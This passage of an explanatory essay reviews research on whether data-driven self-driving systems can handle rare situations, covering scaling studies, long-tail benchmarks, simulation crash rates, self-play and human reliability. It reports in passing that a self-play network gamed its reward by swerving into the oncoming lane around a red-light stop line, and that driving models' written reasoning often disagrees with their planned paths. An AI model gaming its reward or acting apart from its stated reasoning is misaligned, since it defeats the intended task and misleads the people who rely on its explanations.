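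These two exponents describe how to divide compute between model size and data, so they can't be compared with Mobileye's 0.1 or Chinchilla's 0.28, which describe how fast the error falls. If compute is proportional to N times D, the loss is lowest when the two fractions in the formula shrink at the same rate, and the ratio of the two exponents then implies that β is about 1.4 times α. The part of the loss that depends on data therefore falls with a somewhat steeper exponent than the part that depends on model size.

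The best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same computing budget, so they trained on far more examples relative to their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because a model needs more data to learn the less common ways of driving. This hypothesis would fit the theory that models learn rare cases slowly.

A pure power law would be a straight line on logarithmic axes. Waymo's points bend away from that line as computing power grows, and a power law plus a constant fits them much better. The constant may reflect how unpredictable people are, in which case it matters little for safety. But Baniodeh and colleagues list other possible causes, including the limited size of the dataset, repeated passes over the same data, overlap between examples, and the simplified description of the scene that the models receive. The simplified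 description would be more worrying because it omits things a driver can see, just as the record in Pratt's design left out which way a pedestrian's head was turned. More driving hours in the same format would not add the missing information.

For the closed-loop test, the team briefly retrained the models to plan for the Waymo car alone and let them drive in 30-second simulations. The number of failed scenes fell as the computing budget rose, following a curve of the same shape as the loss curve, including a floor. This is good evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. However, a scene counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or progressed much less or much more than the human driver had. The metric mostly measures imitation, since a car could fail for waiting longer than the human at a blind corner or pass while copying a human's bad habit. The curve also combines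 all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how fast collisions fell. The team chose interesting and diverse test scenes from driving logs, so the scenes are harder than average but not necessarily novel.

In a smaller study of which cases improve, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model on between 100 and 80,000 scenes from a public Waymo dataset. In unseen scenes, its off-road rate fell from 35 percent with 100 training scenes to 6.7 percent with 10,000, and its rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 18 to 7.3 percent. With 80,000 scenes, the rates were almost the same, at 6.5 and 7.3 percent. But the model had 1.4 million parameters throughout, so the plateau may reflect its size as much as any limit on learning from data. A reinforcement learning model of similar size reached a collision rate of 2.3 percent with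 10,000 scenes, after a billion steps of simulated practice.

Jeon and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They compared each probe with one that used only the network's raw inputs, to measure how much the network's processing improved the predictions. With more training data, this improvement grew mainly for vehicles that were going straight or making no particular maneuver, which make up over 80 percent of the dataset. It stayed much smaller for vehicles that were turning or reversing, and reversing accounts for less than one percent of the data. A training objective that weights situations by frequency would be expected to produce this pattern. However, a weak internal forecast doesn't always lead to a crash. After training on 5,000 scenes, the imitation model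 had no collisions in the few reversing cases.

### Scenes chosen because they are rare

Waymo has also released a set of difficult scenes for outside researchers. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and language models flagged 6,888 miles as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those. The recordings include animals on the road, cyclists losing control and people directing traffic around construction. Some cities appear only in the test portion.

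A model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight, and it outputs a path for the next five seconds. Since several paths may be acceptable, trained raters scored three alternatives for each scene from 0 to 10, taking off two points for a serious fault, such as an unsafe or illegal move, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. The model's path gets a rater feedback score, which equals the score of a rated path if the two are close enough. At normal speeds, that means within 1.8 meters sideways and 7.2 meters lengthwise at the five-second mark. Beyond those limits the score falls quickly, but never below 4.

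The best published result on the hidden test scenes is 8.135, reported in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). They used Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 and a method that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. The winner of Waymo's 2025 challenge scored 7.99. For comparison, *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 8.13 for the paths the recorded cars actually took.

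These scores don't show that AI now matches human drivers in rare situations. The 8.13 comes from the validation scenes, not the hidden test scenes, and one of Rowe's models scored 8.12 on the validation scenes but 7.91 on the test scenes. The recordings also mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software, so the reference isn't purely human. And because no path scores below 4, a model could choose a terrible path in one scene out of ten, average 8.6 in the rest, and still score about 8.14.

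The dataset contains no ordinary scenes, so it can't directly measure how much worse models perform in unusual ones. The closest substitute is to compare a model's overall score with its score on "Spotlight", a group of specially selected hard scenes. *DriveMA* (2026) reports that one of its models scores 8.06 overall and 7.25 on Spotlight. Other models' scores drop by a similar amount, which is substantial on a scale that in practice runs from 4 to 10.

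The benchmark also provides some evidence about how well models transfer to new places and vehicles. Rowe and colleagues trained one version of their model only on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan, where people drive on the left. It scored 7.74 on Waymo's American validation scenes, compared with 8.12 for the version that had also trained on Waymo data and 5.59 for the underlying vision-language model with no training on driving. Alpamayo 1.5 had trained on data from a different vehicle with different cameras. Seo and Joa converted Waymo's images to suit it without retraining it, and it scored 8.24 on 358 validation scenes before they adjusted its reasoning. These models evidently learned something about driving that applies beyond one country or one car, although they didn't control a car in these tests.

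Tests on German roads gave less favorable results. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) presents KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded around Karlsruhe over two years. The scenarios include accidents, road closures, night driving, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 kilometers per hour. The scoring compares a model's path with labeled examples. A path gets 10 points for driving like the expert, 7 for the right maneuver at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash, with deductions if it is jerky or winding.

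The best model, Alpamayo 2, averaged 5.06. Its median was 3.5, the default score for a path that resembles none of the examples. Three older models that do not reason in words scored between 2.7 and 3.5. Wagner and colleagues reduced the expert's driving to a few simple commands and replayed them through a basic model of a car. The result scored 5.93, which is a ceiling for driving by simple commands, not a human score. The benchmark has no matched set of ordinary scenes, so the low scores may partly come from how strictly it compares paths with the examples.

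It also compared the models' stated reasoning, which is meant to help a car through strange scenes by drawing on general knowledge, with the paths they planned. The two disagreed in 50 to 97 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. The reasoning was better than the path for most models but worse for Alpamayo 2, the best planner in the test. Hiding Alpamayo 2's reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path left its score practically unchanged, at 5.10, so its planning seems to depend little on the reasoning it writes out.

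### Scenes altered on purpose

Measuring how much a model's performance drops when a scene becomes unfamiliar requires holding everything else constant. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version of it. For example, a pedestrian may become an animal, or a parked vehicle may stand at an odd angle. In some pairs the correct response is to ignore the change, as when a traffic cone stands in the next lane. The tests are closed-loop, and the rules forbid training on the altered scenes.

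All seven learned models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested did worse on the altered routes. Their success rates fell by an average of 22.8 percent relative to the ordinary routes. Later systems do better. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that the BridgeDrive model completes 75 percent of the altered routes alone and 94 percent with the ROSE-Drive system added.

| System | Success on ordinary routes | Success on altered routes | Relative fall |
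|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (receives exact object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 32% |
| SimLingo (vision-language model) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 31% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21% |
| BridgeDrive with ROSE-Drive | 99.0% | 94.0% | 5% |
| Hand-written rules with exact object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 2% |

The last row shows that the altered routes are solvable. It isn't a fair comparison, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended those rules to cover the new scenes, and it isn't a human score. The 94 percent belongs to a system built in three stages, and it is evidence about unfamiliar scenes only if none of those stages used these routes.

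The largest losses came on routes that called for unfamiliar behavior, such as stopping and waiting because trucks or hay bales blocked the whole road. On these routes, a score that combines success with rule-following fell by 54 percent on average for the four best of the original models. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so poor perception can't explain why it failed to stop. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it, and the score of all four models fell from around 100 to zero. TransFuser++ crashed even though a printed picture doesn't change what its lidar measures.

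These results fit the stronger reading of premise 2, that fitting patterns is the wrong kind of process for driving, better than any result in the scaling studies does. The models had learned to respond to particular objects in particular layouts and had no general rule against driving into solid things. But these were research models trained largely in a simulator with few kinds of objects and situations. A network is unlikely to learn that all solid objects are obstacles from examples of only a few kinds, and real roads have far more variety.

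### A simulated crash rate

In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a crash rate directly in simulation. They built simulated traffic in which drivers, cyclists and pedestrians sometimes do dangerous things, with probabilities meant to reproduce real crash statistics. The simulator makes these events more frequent so that crashes happen sooner, then corrects the estimate for the change. Over about 6,000 test runs, the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed at a rate of 4.16 times per thousand miles. This is about 2,000 times the rate that Sun and colleagues give for an average human driver, 1.86 crashes per million miles.

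At this crash rate, a fleet would have had about 1.1 million crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. The rate doesn't carry over to deployed cars, because Autoware is a research and development platform that hasn't had the years of correction a commercial service goes through. Its standard planner also consists mainly of hand-written rules and optimization, so the result isn't about a data-driven system in the sense used here. But the test was easier than real driving in one way, because the planner received perfect information about its surroundings.

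The comparison with people is also uneven because the human figure is close to the American rate of police-reported crashes, which leaves out many minor collisions, while a simulator counts every contact. The simulated rate also depends on how realistically the other road users behave. In a separate demonstration, another vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop and then pulled away so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues say that Autoware was not the main cause, though its caution contributed. TeraSim is better suited to finding such weaknesses than to predicting how often a commercial fleet will crash.

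### Compounding error

Researchers have known for decades about two mechanisms that explain much of this. One affects any system that learns by imitation and then acts on its own output. Suppose a network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as the car is where a human driver would have put it. A mistake puts the car slightly out of place, in a position that the recordings seldom contain, so the next mistake is more likely. In the worst case, the network gets every remaining step wrong. Over T steps, we should expect about εT first mistakes, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the total can reach εT². If the network could always recover, the total would be only about εT. With ε = 0.0001 and 300 steps, which is 30 seconds at ten steps a second, we should expect 0.03 bad steps if the network always recovers and as many as 9 if it doesn't.

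Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010, but engineers had encountered the problem earlier. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van from camera images. A person who drives well provides few examples of returning to the middle of the lane. Pomerleau therefore shifted the recorded images sideways and paired them with the steering that would bring the van back.

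In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed in a kart-racing game that more of the same data may not help. Extra laps of expert driving did not stop the network from falling off the track, because the laps were all alike. They then let the network drive, had the expert supply the right steering for the positions it reached, and retrained it on those examples. After 15 rounds it no longer fell off. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which uses the same type of training, beat SimLingo by 30.8 points on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar-behavior routes but did worse where the right response was to ignore the change.

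Compounding error is a weakness of pure imitation, and current developers have several ways to address it, including closed-loop reinforcement learning. Scale still helps despite this weakness, since Waymo's larger imitation models also failed less often in closed-loop simulation. Compounding error comes more from the car being slightly out of position than from unfamiliar scenes, although an unfamiliar scene is a common cause of the first mistake.

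### Shortcut learning

The other mechanism is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. In Mobileye's example, mentioned earlier, a network infers "go" from the movement of other cars.

In 2018, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale of Waymo described a related shortcut. An imitation network that is given a car's past motion can continue it without learning why the driver slowed down or turned, so they had to hide the past motion in half of the training examples. The following year, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine demonstrated the effect with video games. Networks trained to imitate a player performed worse when the player's previous action was printed on the screen. This happened despite the extra information, because repeating the last action is nearly always right in a recording.

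Public benchmarks can reward the same behavior. Xu and colleagues note that models do well on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, by extending the car's past motion without using the cameras.

Jeon and colleagues tested whether their models depended on other cars by removing all other vehicles from simulated scenes. The models left the road more often and made less progress toward the goal, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. Most of the training scenes contain several vehicles, and the models had apparently learned to use them as a guide to where the road went or how to drive along it. The effect shrank as the amount of training data grew.

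The network's internal activity began to distinguish the vehicle it was about to hit only in the last second or so before a collision, too late to avoid it. When Jeon and colleagues altered the network's internal representation of another vehicle, the car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model and 40 of 64 for a larger prediction model. In many of these cases the new plan was safer. So the networks can often plan around a hazard once they represent it correctly, and much of their weakness is that they recognize too late which vehicle matters.

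### How far the scores can be trusted

Both the Waymo long-tail test and KITScenes are open-loop, so they can't detect compounding error. Some open-loop scores predict driving better than others. In simulated scenes where Wagner and colleagues could check this, their own score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop performance. The usual measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's, had a correlation of −0.45, where −1 would be ideal because a smaller distance is better. Squared, these correlations show that the two measures account for about 35 and 20 percent of the variation in closed-loop results.

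Two versions of a model can also rank differently on the two kinds of test. When Seo and Joa removed the written reasoning from Alpamayo 1.5, its planned paths came 3 percent closer to the recorded ones. In simulations reconstructed from real trips, however, the modified model got through only 243 of 300 scenes without causing a collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unmodified model. The gap of nine scenes is small, and each scene was run only once.

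Baniodeh and colleagues found close agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. They attribute the difference from earlier studies to the fact that those studies compared models of different designs, while theirs changed only the scale. An open-loop score may therefore be a reasonable guide when enlarging one model but a poor one when choosing between models of different designs.

Closed-loop scores have problems too. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that if a test counts only whether a car reaches its goal, stopping correctly in front of an impassable gap gets the same score as failing. This matters a great deal in rare situations, where stopping is often the right response.

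The more basic limitation is that people have to think of the scenes. Waymo's search for unusual recordings started from written criteria, and Fail2Drive covers 17 kinds of altered scene. TeraSim combines events in ways its designers didn't plan, but they defined each event, its trigger and its probability. A failure in such a test can be conclusive, since a model that drives into a wall has not learned to avoid walls. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because a model may handle all 17 kinds of scene in Fail2Drive and fail on another kind that nobody thought to include. A published test also loses its value once developers train on its scenes, which they have good reason to do if they want a safer car.

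## Experiments with methods aimed at rare situations

Training a car on the scenes used to test it makes the test unreliable, but it may still make the car safer, and much current research deliberately adds rare situations to training. If this works, it answers the weaker reading of premise 2, that more data brings diminishing returns. It does not answer the stronger reading, that pattern-fitting is the wrong kind of process, because people can only add situations they already know about. Answering the stronger reading requires a method that helps in situations nobody thought to include.

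### Finding and multiplying rare cases

Mobileye's scenario boosting changes what training tries to minimize. Let s be a scenario with a name, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and let G(s) be a source of many variations of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the expected loss over all driving with

min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ], where θ is the network's parameters and E[ℓ] is its average loss on examples drawn from G(s).

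Training averages the loss within each scenario, finds the scenario with the worst average and adjusts the network to lower that average. The scenario's frequency p no longer matters. If the network fails completely on the fallen motorcyclist, training adjusts it only for that scenario until another becomes the worst. Averaging within a scenario also keeps a single mislabeled image from dominating training, as can happen in older "boosting" methods that focus on the worst individual examples.

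According to Mobileye's theory of noise, making a rare case more common in the training data could greatly reduce the number of steps needed to learn it. In the earlier example, a case with a probability of one in a million needed about a billion training steps. If developers raise its share of the training data to one in a hundred, noise adds no delay and the network needs only the hundred or so steps it takes for the case to appear.

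Mobileye uses an AI agent called Meteor to find scenarios that its driving model handles badly. Meteor examines the model's failures and proposes a cause, for example that the model overlooks people whose legs or head are hidden. It then writes search queries such as "feet hidden by car hood", retrieves matching clips from an index of millions of hours of driving, and checks whether the model does worse on them than on average. If it does, the clips are used for training. When there is too little real footage, a second tool, Genario, generates variations with different obstacles, lighting and weather.

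Neither the research post nor Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports how much any of this reduced errors. Because the objective ignores frequency, a scenario that a fleet meets once a decade can take effort away from one it meets every day. The maximum may also keep selecting a scenario whose remaining loss no network can remove. For example, if drivers pass an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, no network can get its average cross-entropy on the recorded choice below 0.69.

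The method is also limited to failures that Meteor can describe. Mobileye says the aim is not to address "black swan" events, combinations of conditions so unusual that nobody can realistically train for them. The strong form of the claim is about these events.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, report measured gains from increasing the number of rare cases. Dashcams record many unusual events, but only through one forward camera, while Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo R1 takes four views as input. Each example starts with dashcam video of a real event. The system estimates the car's path from the video, and a video generator then fills in the missing side and rear views. For the rear views, it draws on earlier frames from the front camera, which show what the car has since driven past.

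Fine-tuning on this material raised Alpamayo R1's score on rare events in a closed-loop simulator from 0.534 to 0.748 and cut its collision rate from 58.8 percent to zero. Training on real multi-camera recordings gave a score of 0.764, so using invented views instead lowered the score by only 0.016.

However, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen clips, which alone raised the score to 0.716 and cut collisions to 11.1 percent. The long-tail video accounts for only the remaining 0.032 of the score. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the collision rates look like fractions of a smaller number, since 58.8 percent is 10 out of 17 and 11.1 percent is 2 out of 18. The rare footage may therefore have prevented only two collisions.

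Adding more clips of rare situations from a Waymo dataset improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. The score at complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the new clips having too few intersections where people or cones direct traffic. The overall average didn't change. So the extra clips helped mostly in situations that resembled them, which is what Chollet calls local generalization.

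### Generated worlds

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop in response to what the car does, often by generating video. Waymo used Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to build the generative model mentioned earlier, and has shown it simulating a tornado and an elephant on the road.

A generator can combine elements of its training data into new scenes. The fleet's recordings don't include the elephant, but Genie 3 was trained on a vast range of video, which probably included both elephants and roads. Combining them is useful because it turns knowledge from unrelated video into driving practice. But a generator's output depends only on its training data, its instructions and random numbers, so it can't supply facts that none of these contain. If none of them show how an elephant reacts to a braking car, the reaction in the generated scene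 is made up, and a driving system that practices on the scene learns that made-up reaction.

Scene generators also learn how common things are, so without instructions they mostly produce ordinary traffic. Someone still has to think of rare situations, such as an encounter with an elephant, and request them. Developers also have to supply the correct response to each generated scene, or a reward that leads the network to learn it.

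OpenLongTail shows roughly how much a generator invents when it produces side and rear views from front-camera footage. In places it had not trained on, the typical pixel error in these views was about a quarter of the full brightness range, although the views were mostly consistent with one another. A pedestrian beside the car whom the front camera never captured would appear in the generated view only by luck. Models can evidently learn from such images anyway, but the generator fills in the edges of a rare event with an estimate of what is usually there.

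*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of a more modest kind of generated data. It compares DrivoR, an imitation model, with and without SimScale, a set of simulated examples of recovering from unusual positions. The extra data raised DrivoR's score on one difficult benchmark from 48.3 to 54.7. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator reconstructed from real scenes, the average rose only from 35.7 to 38.1. The HUGSIM score rose sharply in scenes of medium difficulty, from 34.6 to 50.3, but fell in the easy, hard and extreme ones. Rowe and colleagues point out that SimScale selects examples that do well on the first benchmark's own measure, which may explain part of the larger gain there.

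Developers can also use a world model to drive. Wagner and colleagues tested one, Epona, on their rare German scenes, and it scored 2.74 out of 10, the lowest of seven driving models. This suggests that predicting video doesn't by itself produce good plans, though the result comes from a single model that wasn't adapted to the new cameras.

### Broad knowledge and reasoning

A vision-language model trained on text and pictures may recognize a flood or a funeral procession even if no driving log contains one. Vision-language-action models also output a driving path, and many write out some reasoning first. Nvidia trained *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on examples of such reasoning labeled by people and automated tools, then used reinforcement learning, and has tested the model on a vehicle. Waymo's slower vision-language model is also meant to help with rare situations.

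*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of learning to reason. Its dataset holds 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from the robotaxi developer Motional. Motional selected them from 10,000 hours of human driving, according to *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026). Each clip had to contain something unusual that changed how the car drove. Language models drafted annotations, and people checked them. The annotations describe where things are and how they move, what the driver did and why, and the risks of other actions.

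The team trained the same network on the same clips with and without these annotations. The planning score, out of 100, was 64.98 without them and 73.09 with all three kinds. By a rough calculation from the score's components, about half the gain came from fewer at-fault collisions and less driving off the road. The other half came mostly from paths closer to the human driver's.

The better network planned without writing out any reasoning during the test. Huang and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its reasoning and then planned from it. That version scored 70.23, compared with 70.91 for the equivalent network that planned directly, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 meters in the extra 1.5 seconds. The annotations seem to have helped by giving the network more to learn from each clip than a recorded path does.

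This was an open-loop test, and the test clips came from the same collection as the training clips. It shows that reasoning annotations help with rare kinds of situation that are present in training, but not whether they help with novel ones. Training on rare scenes mattered at least as much as the annotations. A version of the network trained on a more ordinary driving dataset scored only 52.63, although differences between the two datasets' cameras may explain part of the gap.

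Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained on neither dataset, scored 50.45. It lost most of its points for driving differently from the recorded human driver. It scored 90.3 on the collision component, about the same as two older planners trained on the nuReasoning clips.

General-purpose models have a different weakness. Broad knowledge did not give the models tested a precise understanding of the road, though driving examples improved it quickly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro located objects accurately in fewer than 3 percent of the questions that tested this skill, and it judged the risk of alternative actions correctly 38 percent of the time. After training on Huang and colleagues' dataset, which contains these questions, a much smaller open model improved from 45 to 82 percent on the risk questions.

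The KITScenes results are better evidence that broad knowledge helps. Wagner and colleagues asked general-purpose models with no driving-specific training to plan a path through the rare German scenes. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05, ahead of two older networks built for driving, UniAD at 3.29 and DMAD at 3.52. Knowledge from outside driving seems to help in strange scenes, contrary to the stronger reading of premise 2. The comparison isn't clean, because the models also differ in size, age and training data, and the driving networks were working with unfamiliar cameras. AutoVLA, a driving model that reasons, scored 3.13, so reasoning didn't guarantee a better score.

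Knowledge expressed in words can make a car safer only if the car acts on it, and these models often don't. Alpamayo 2 carried out all its stated actions in only 14 percent of scenes. When Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models' reasoning so random that it was nonsense, the planned paths got only moderately worse, which suggests that the models plan mostly from the images.

By contrast, when AutoVLA's stated action and its path disagreed and scored differently, the stated action scored higher 86 percent of the time. Using a simple model of a car to convert stated actions into paths improved the scores of eight of the ten models, but not the two Alpamayo models. These results are open-loop. In Seo and Joa's closed-loop test, Alpamayo 1.5 did slightly better with its reasoning than without it.

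### Self-play

In self-play, copies of one network control all the road users in a simulation, and the network learns by reinforcement from what happens to each of them, so no recordings of human driving are required. Programs have mastered chess and Go this way. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple applied the method to driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), using a simulator called Gigaflow.

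Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world. They gain reward for reaching their goals and lose it for collisions, running red lights and harsh maneuvers. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Road users can't observe each other's weights, so each has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbors. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, about 2,000 times what a person drives in a long life, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

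Gigaflow's training had the problem that Liu and Feng describe. As the network improved, ordinary traffic dominated the data and provided almost no gradient. The team therefore discarded up to 80 percent of the samples and kept those in which an action was noticeably better or worse than the network had predicted. This concentrates training on informative moments without requiring anyone to specify scenarios, as scenario boosting does.

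The resulting network beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks without training on their recorded data. However, its training maps were altered versions of maps from one of the benchmarks, CARLA. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo recordings, the network had 187 collisions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them all and judged that five were both avoidable and the network's fault.

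The network also learned maneuvers that nobody had scripted. When road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without signals, every car eventually got through. When oncoming traffic made a three-point turn impossible, a car drove around the block instead. This is some of the best evidence that a learned system can handle situations its engineers never listed. But its 1.6 billion kilometers of training in chaotic traffic may have included many similar blockages, whereas Premise 3 is about people who cope without that much practice.

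In simulated traffic, Gigaflow's network drove more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. For reference, the paper mentions that American drivers average 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. The two figures are hard to compare because the other road users in the simulation were copies of the same network, all set to put safety first. The network also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, with some noise and some road users hidden, so it never had to recognize anything in a camera image.

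Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much easier it is for a self-play network to drive among copies of itself. Their smaller network collided in 1.0 percent of scenes with copies and 2.7 percent of scenes with replays of recorded human drivers. Self-play rewards any habits that work among the copies, and human habits may differ. The team then trained a simple imitation network on 30 minutes of human driving and penalized the self-play network for straying too far from it. At-fault collisions with the replayed humans fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent of scenes, compared with 1.6 percent for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving.

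Very little human data helped a lot with collisions, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The 30 minutes of human data don't include the maps and starting positions, which came from a large collection of Waymo recordings. The replayed drivers couldn't react to the car.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, University of Tartu, 2026) illustrates what self-play fails to teach. The study's networks scored about 30 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow's scored 93, but they were a tenth of the size and had far less practice, so the gap is weak evidence of how good self-play can get. Their specific mistakes are more informative. The simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so the network sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to get around it, which researchers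 call reward hacking. The network let a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk go first in only 39 percent of trials, and hiding the lines that mark who must yield changed its behavior in only one of 63 trials.

Yet the better of the two networks hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's did. Avoiding a collision depends on physics, which is the same in every simulation. Right of way is a convention, which a network can't learn by practicing with copies of itself unless the reward includes it.

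It is also unclear how much of the success comes from self-play. *CaRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning without self-play scored 93.1 on the nuPlan benchmark, close to Gigaflow's 93.8. It used a thousandth as many samples as Gigaflow, but a similar amount of computing overall.

Rowe and colleagues ran a more direct comparison and extended self-play to camera images. They first trained a teacher network that receives exact positions. A second network then drove all the cars in a simple rendered world of boxes, lanes and lights, and learned to copy the path the teacher would take from each position it reached. Finally, they adapted the second network's image-processing part to real photographs and left its planning part unchanged. The best version averaged 38.5 in HUGSIM, slightly higher than the 35.7 for DrivoR, which has the same design but was trained by imitating people.

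In the extreme scenes, where other drivers try to cause a crash, the self-play network scored 21.6 against DrivoR's 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that DrivoR tends to drive fast and so escapes the attackers, while the self-play network yields and gets stuck. In collisions, however, DrivoR was moving at 5.3 meters per second on average and the self-play network at 2.0, so the score may not measure what matters for safety in these scenes.

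The team also trained a simpler version of the network in three ways in the same box world:

| Training in the box world | Average HUGSIM score | Score in extreme scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| Correction from the positions it reached, controlling one car | 30.1 | 24.3 |
| The same, controlling all cars (self-play) | 33.2 | 24.6 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the network drive and correcting its mistakes, a method that addresses compounding error. Self-play added three points on average and almost nothing in the extreme scenes.

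### Situations nobody imagined

Scenario boosting and OpenLongTail make known rare cases more common in training, and world models do much the same for cases a developer can describe. To the extent that these methods work, they answer the weaker reading of premise 2, but the measured gains so far are modest. Only broad prior knowledge and self-play could plausibly help with cases nobody has imagined.

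Self-play and vision-language models would help with different cases. A self-play network can learn to get around almost any arrangement of vehicles, but Rowe and colleagues' simulated world has no debris, unusual obstacles or weather, so a network can't learn there that a sheet of water may hide a washed-out road. A vision-language model may well have learned this, but the path it plans may not reflect it. Combining the two is an obvious next step, but none of these experiments tests the combination on kinds of situations withheld from every stage of training.

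Such a test would be hard to arrange. A developer can remove every flooded road from a driving dataset, but can't easily remove them from the text and video that a large general-purpose model learned from. If the car then stops at the water, it has handled a situation that was missing from its driving data but included in its other training data. Similarly, people who stop at a flooded road for the first time have usually heard about floods or seen them on television.

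## How robust human drivers are, and how they learn

Premise 3 of the skeptical argument is that humans and animals cope with rare and novel situations without much data about them. For human drivers, this is a claim about both how well they drive and how they learn. Crash statistics and experiments support parts of both claims, but people handle some kinds of surprise badly.

### Vance's argument and the crash statistics

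Alyssa Vance made a well-known case for human reliability in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022). Vance suggested that self-driving cars had progressed more slowly than other uses of deep learning because they have to match people's worst-case performance, while machine-learning benchmarks measure average-case performance. On MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best networks get about 99.9 percent right, and a test of 10,000 images can't measure reliability much beyond that. American traffic kills about one person per 100 million miles. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile, only one decision in ten billion ends in a death. By Vance's estimate, this makes drivers about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model.

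The death rate in this calculation is roughly right. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports 39,254 deaths over 3.29 trillion miles, or 1.19 per 100 million miles. Because deaths are so rare, the risk is easier to grasp in years of driving than in miles. Dividing total miles by the number of registered vehicles in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives about 10,650 miles per vehicle per year. Most crashes involve more than one driver, so the table below uses the number of drivers involved rather than the number of crashes. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists these driver counts from both NHTSA's data and its own broader estimates.

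| Event in 2024 | Miles driven per driver involved | Years at 10,650 miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including unreported ones (NSC estimate) | 141,000 | 13 |
| Crash reported to police | 301,000 | 28 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.07 million | 101 |
| Fatal crash | 59 million | 5,600 |

The figure of 100 decisions per mile is much less secure. Commenters on Vance's post objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. If only one decision per mile is critical, the failure rate becomes one in 100 million. A driver who drifts towards the next lane usually notices and steers back, so the death rate depends on how well people notice and correct errors as well as how often they make them. MNIST measures single judgments with no chance to correct them. Pure imitation networks lack this ability to recover when their small errors compound.

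Drivers' skill explains only part of today's low death rate. The American traffic death rate was 3.35 per 100 million miles driven in 1975, almost three times what it is now. Human brains have stayed the same since then, while cars, roads, seat belt use, drunk-driving laws and emergency medicine have changed.

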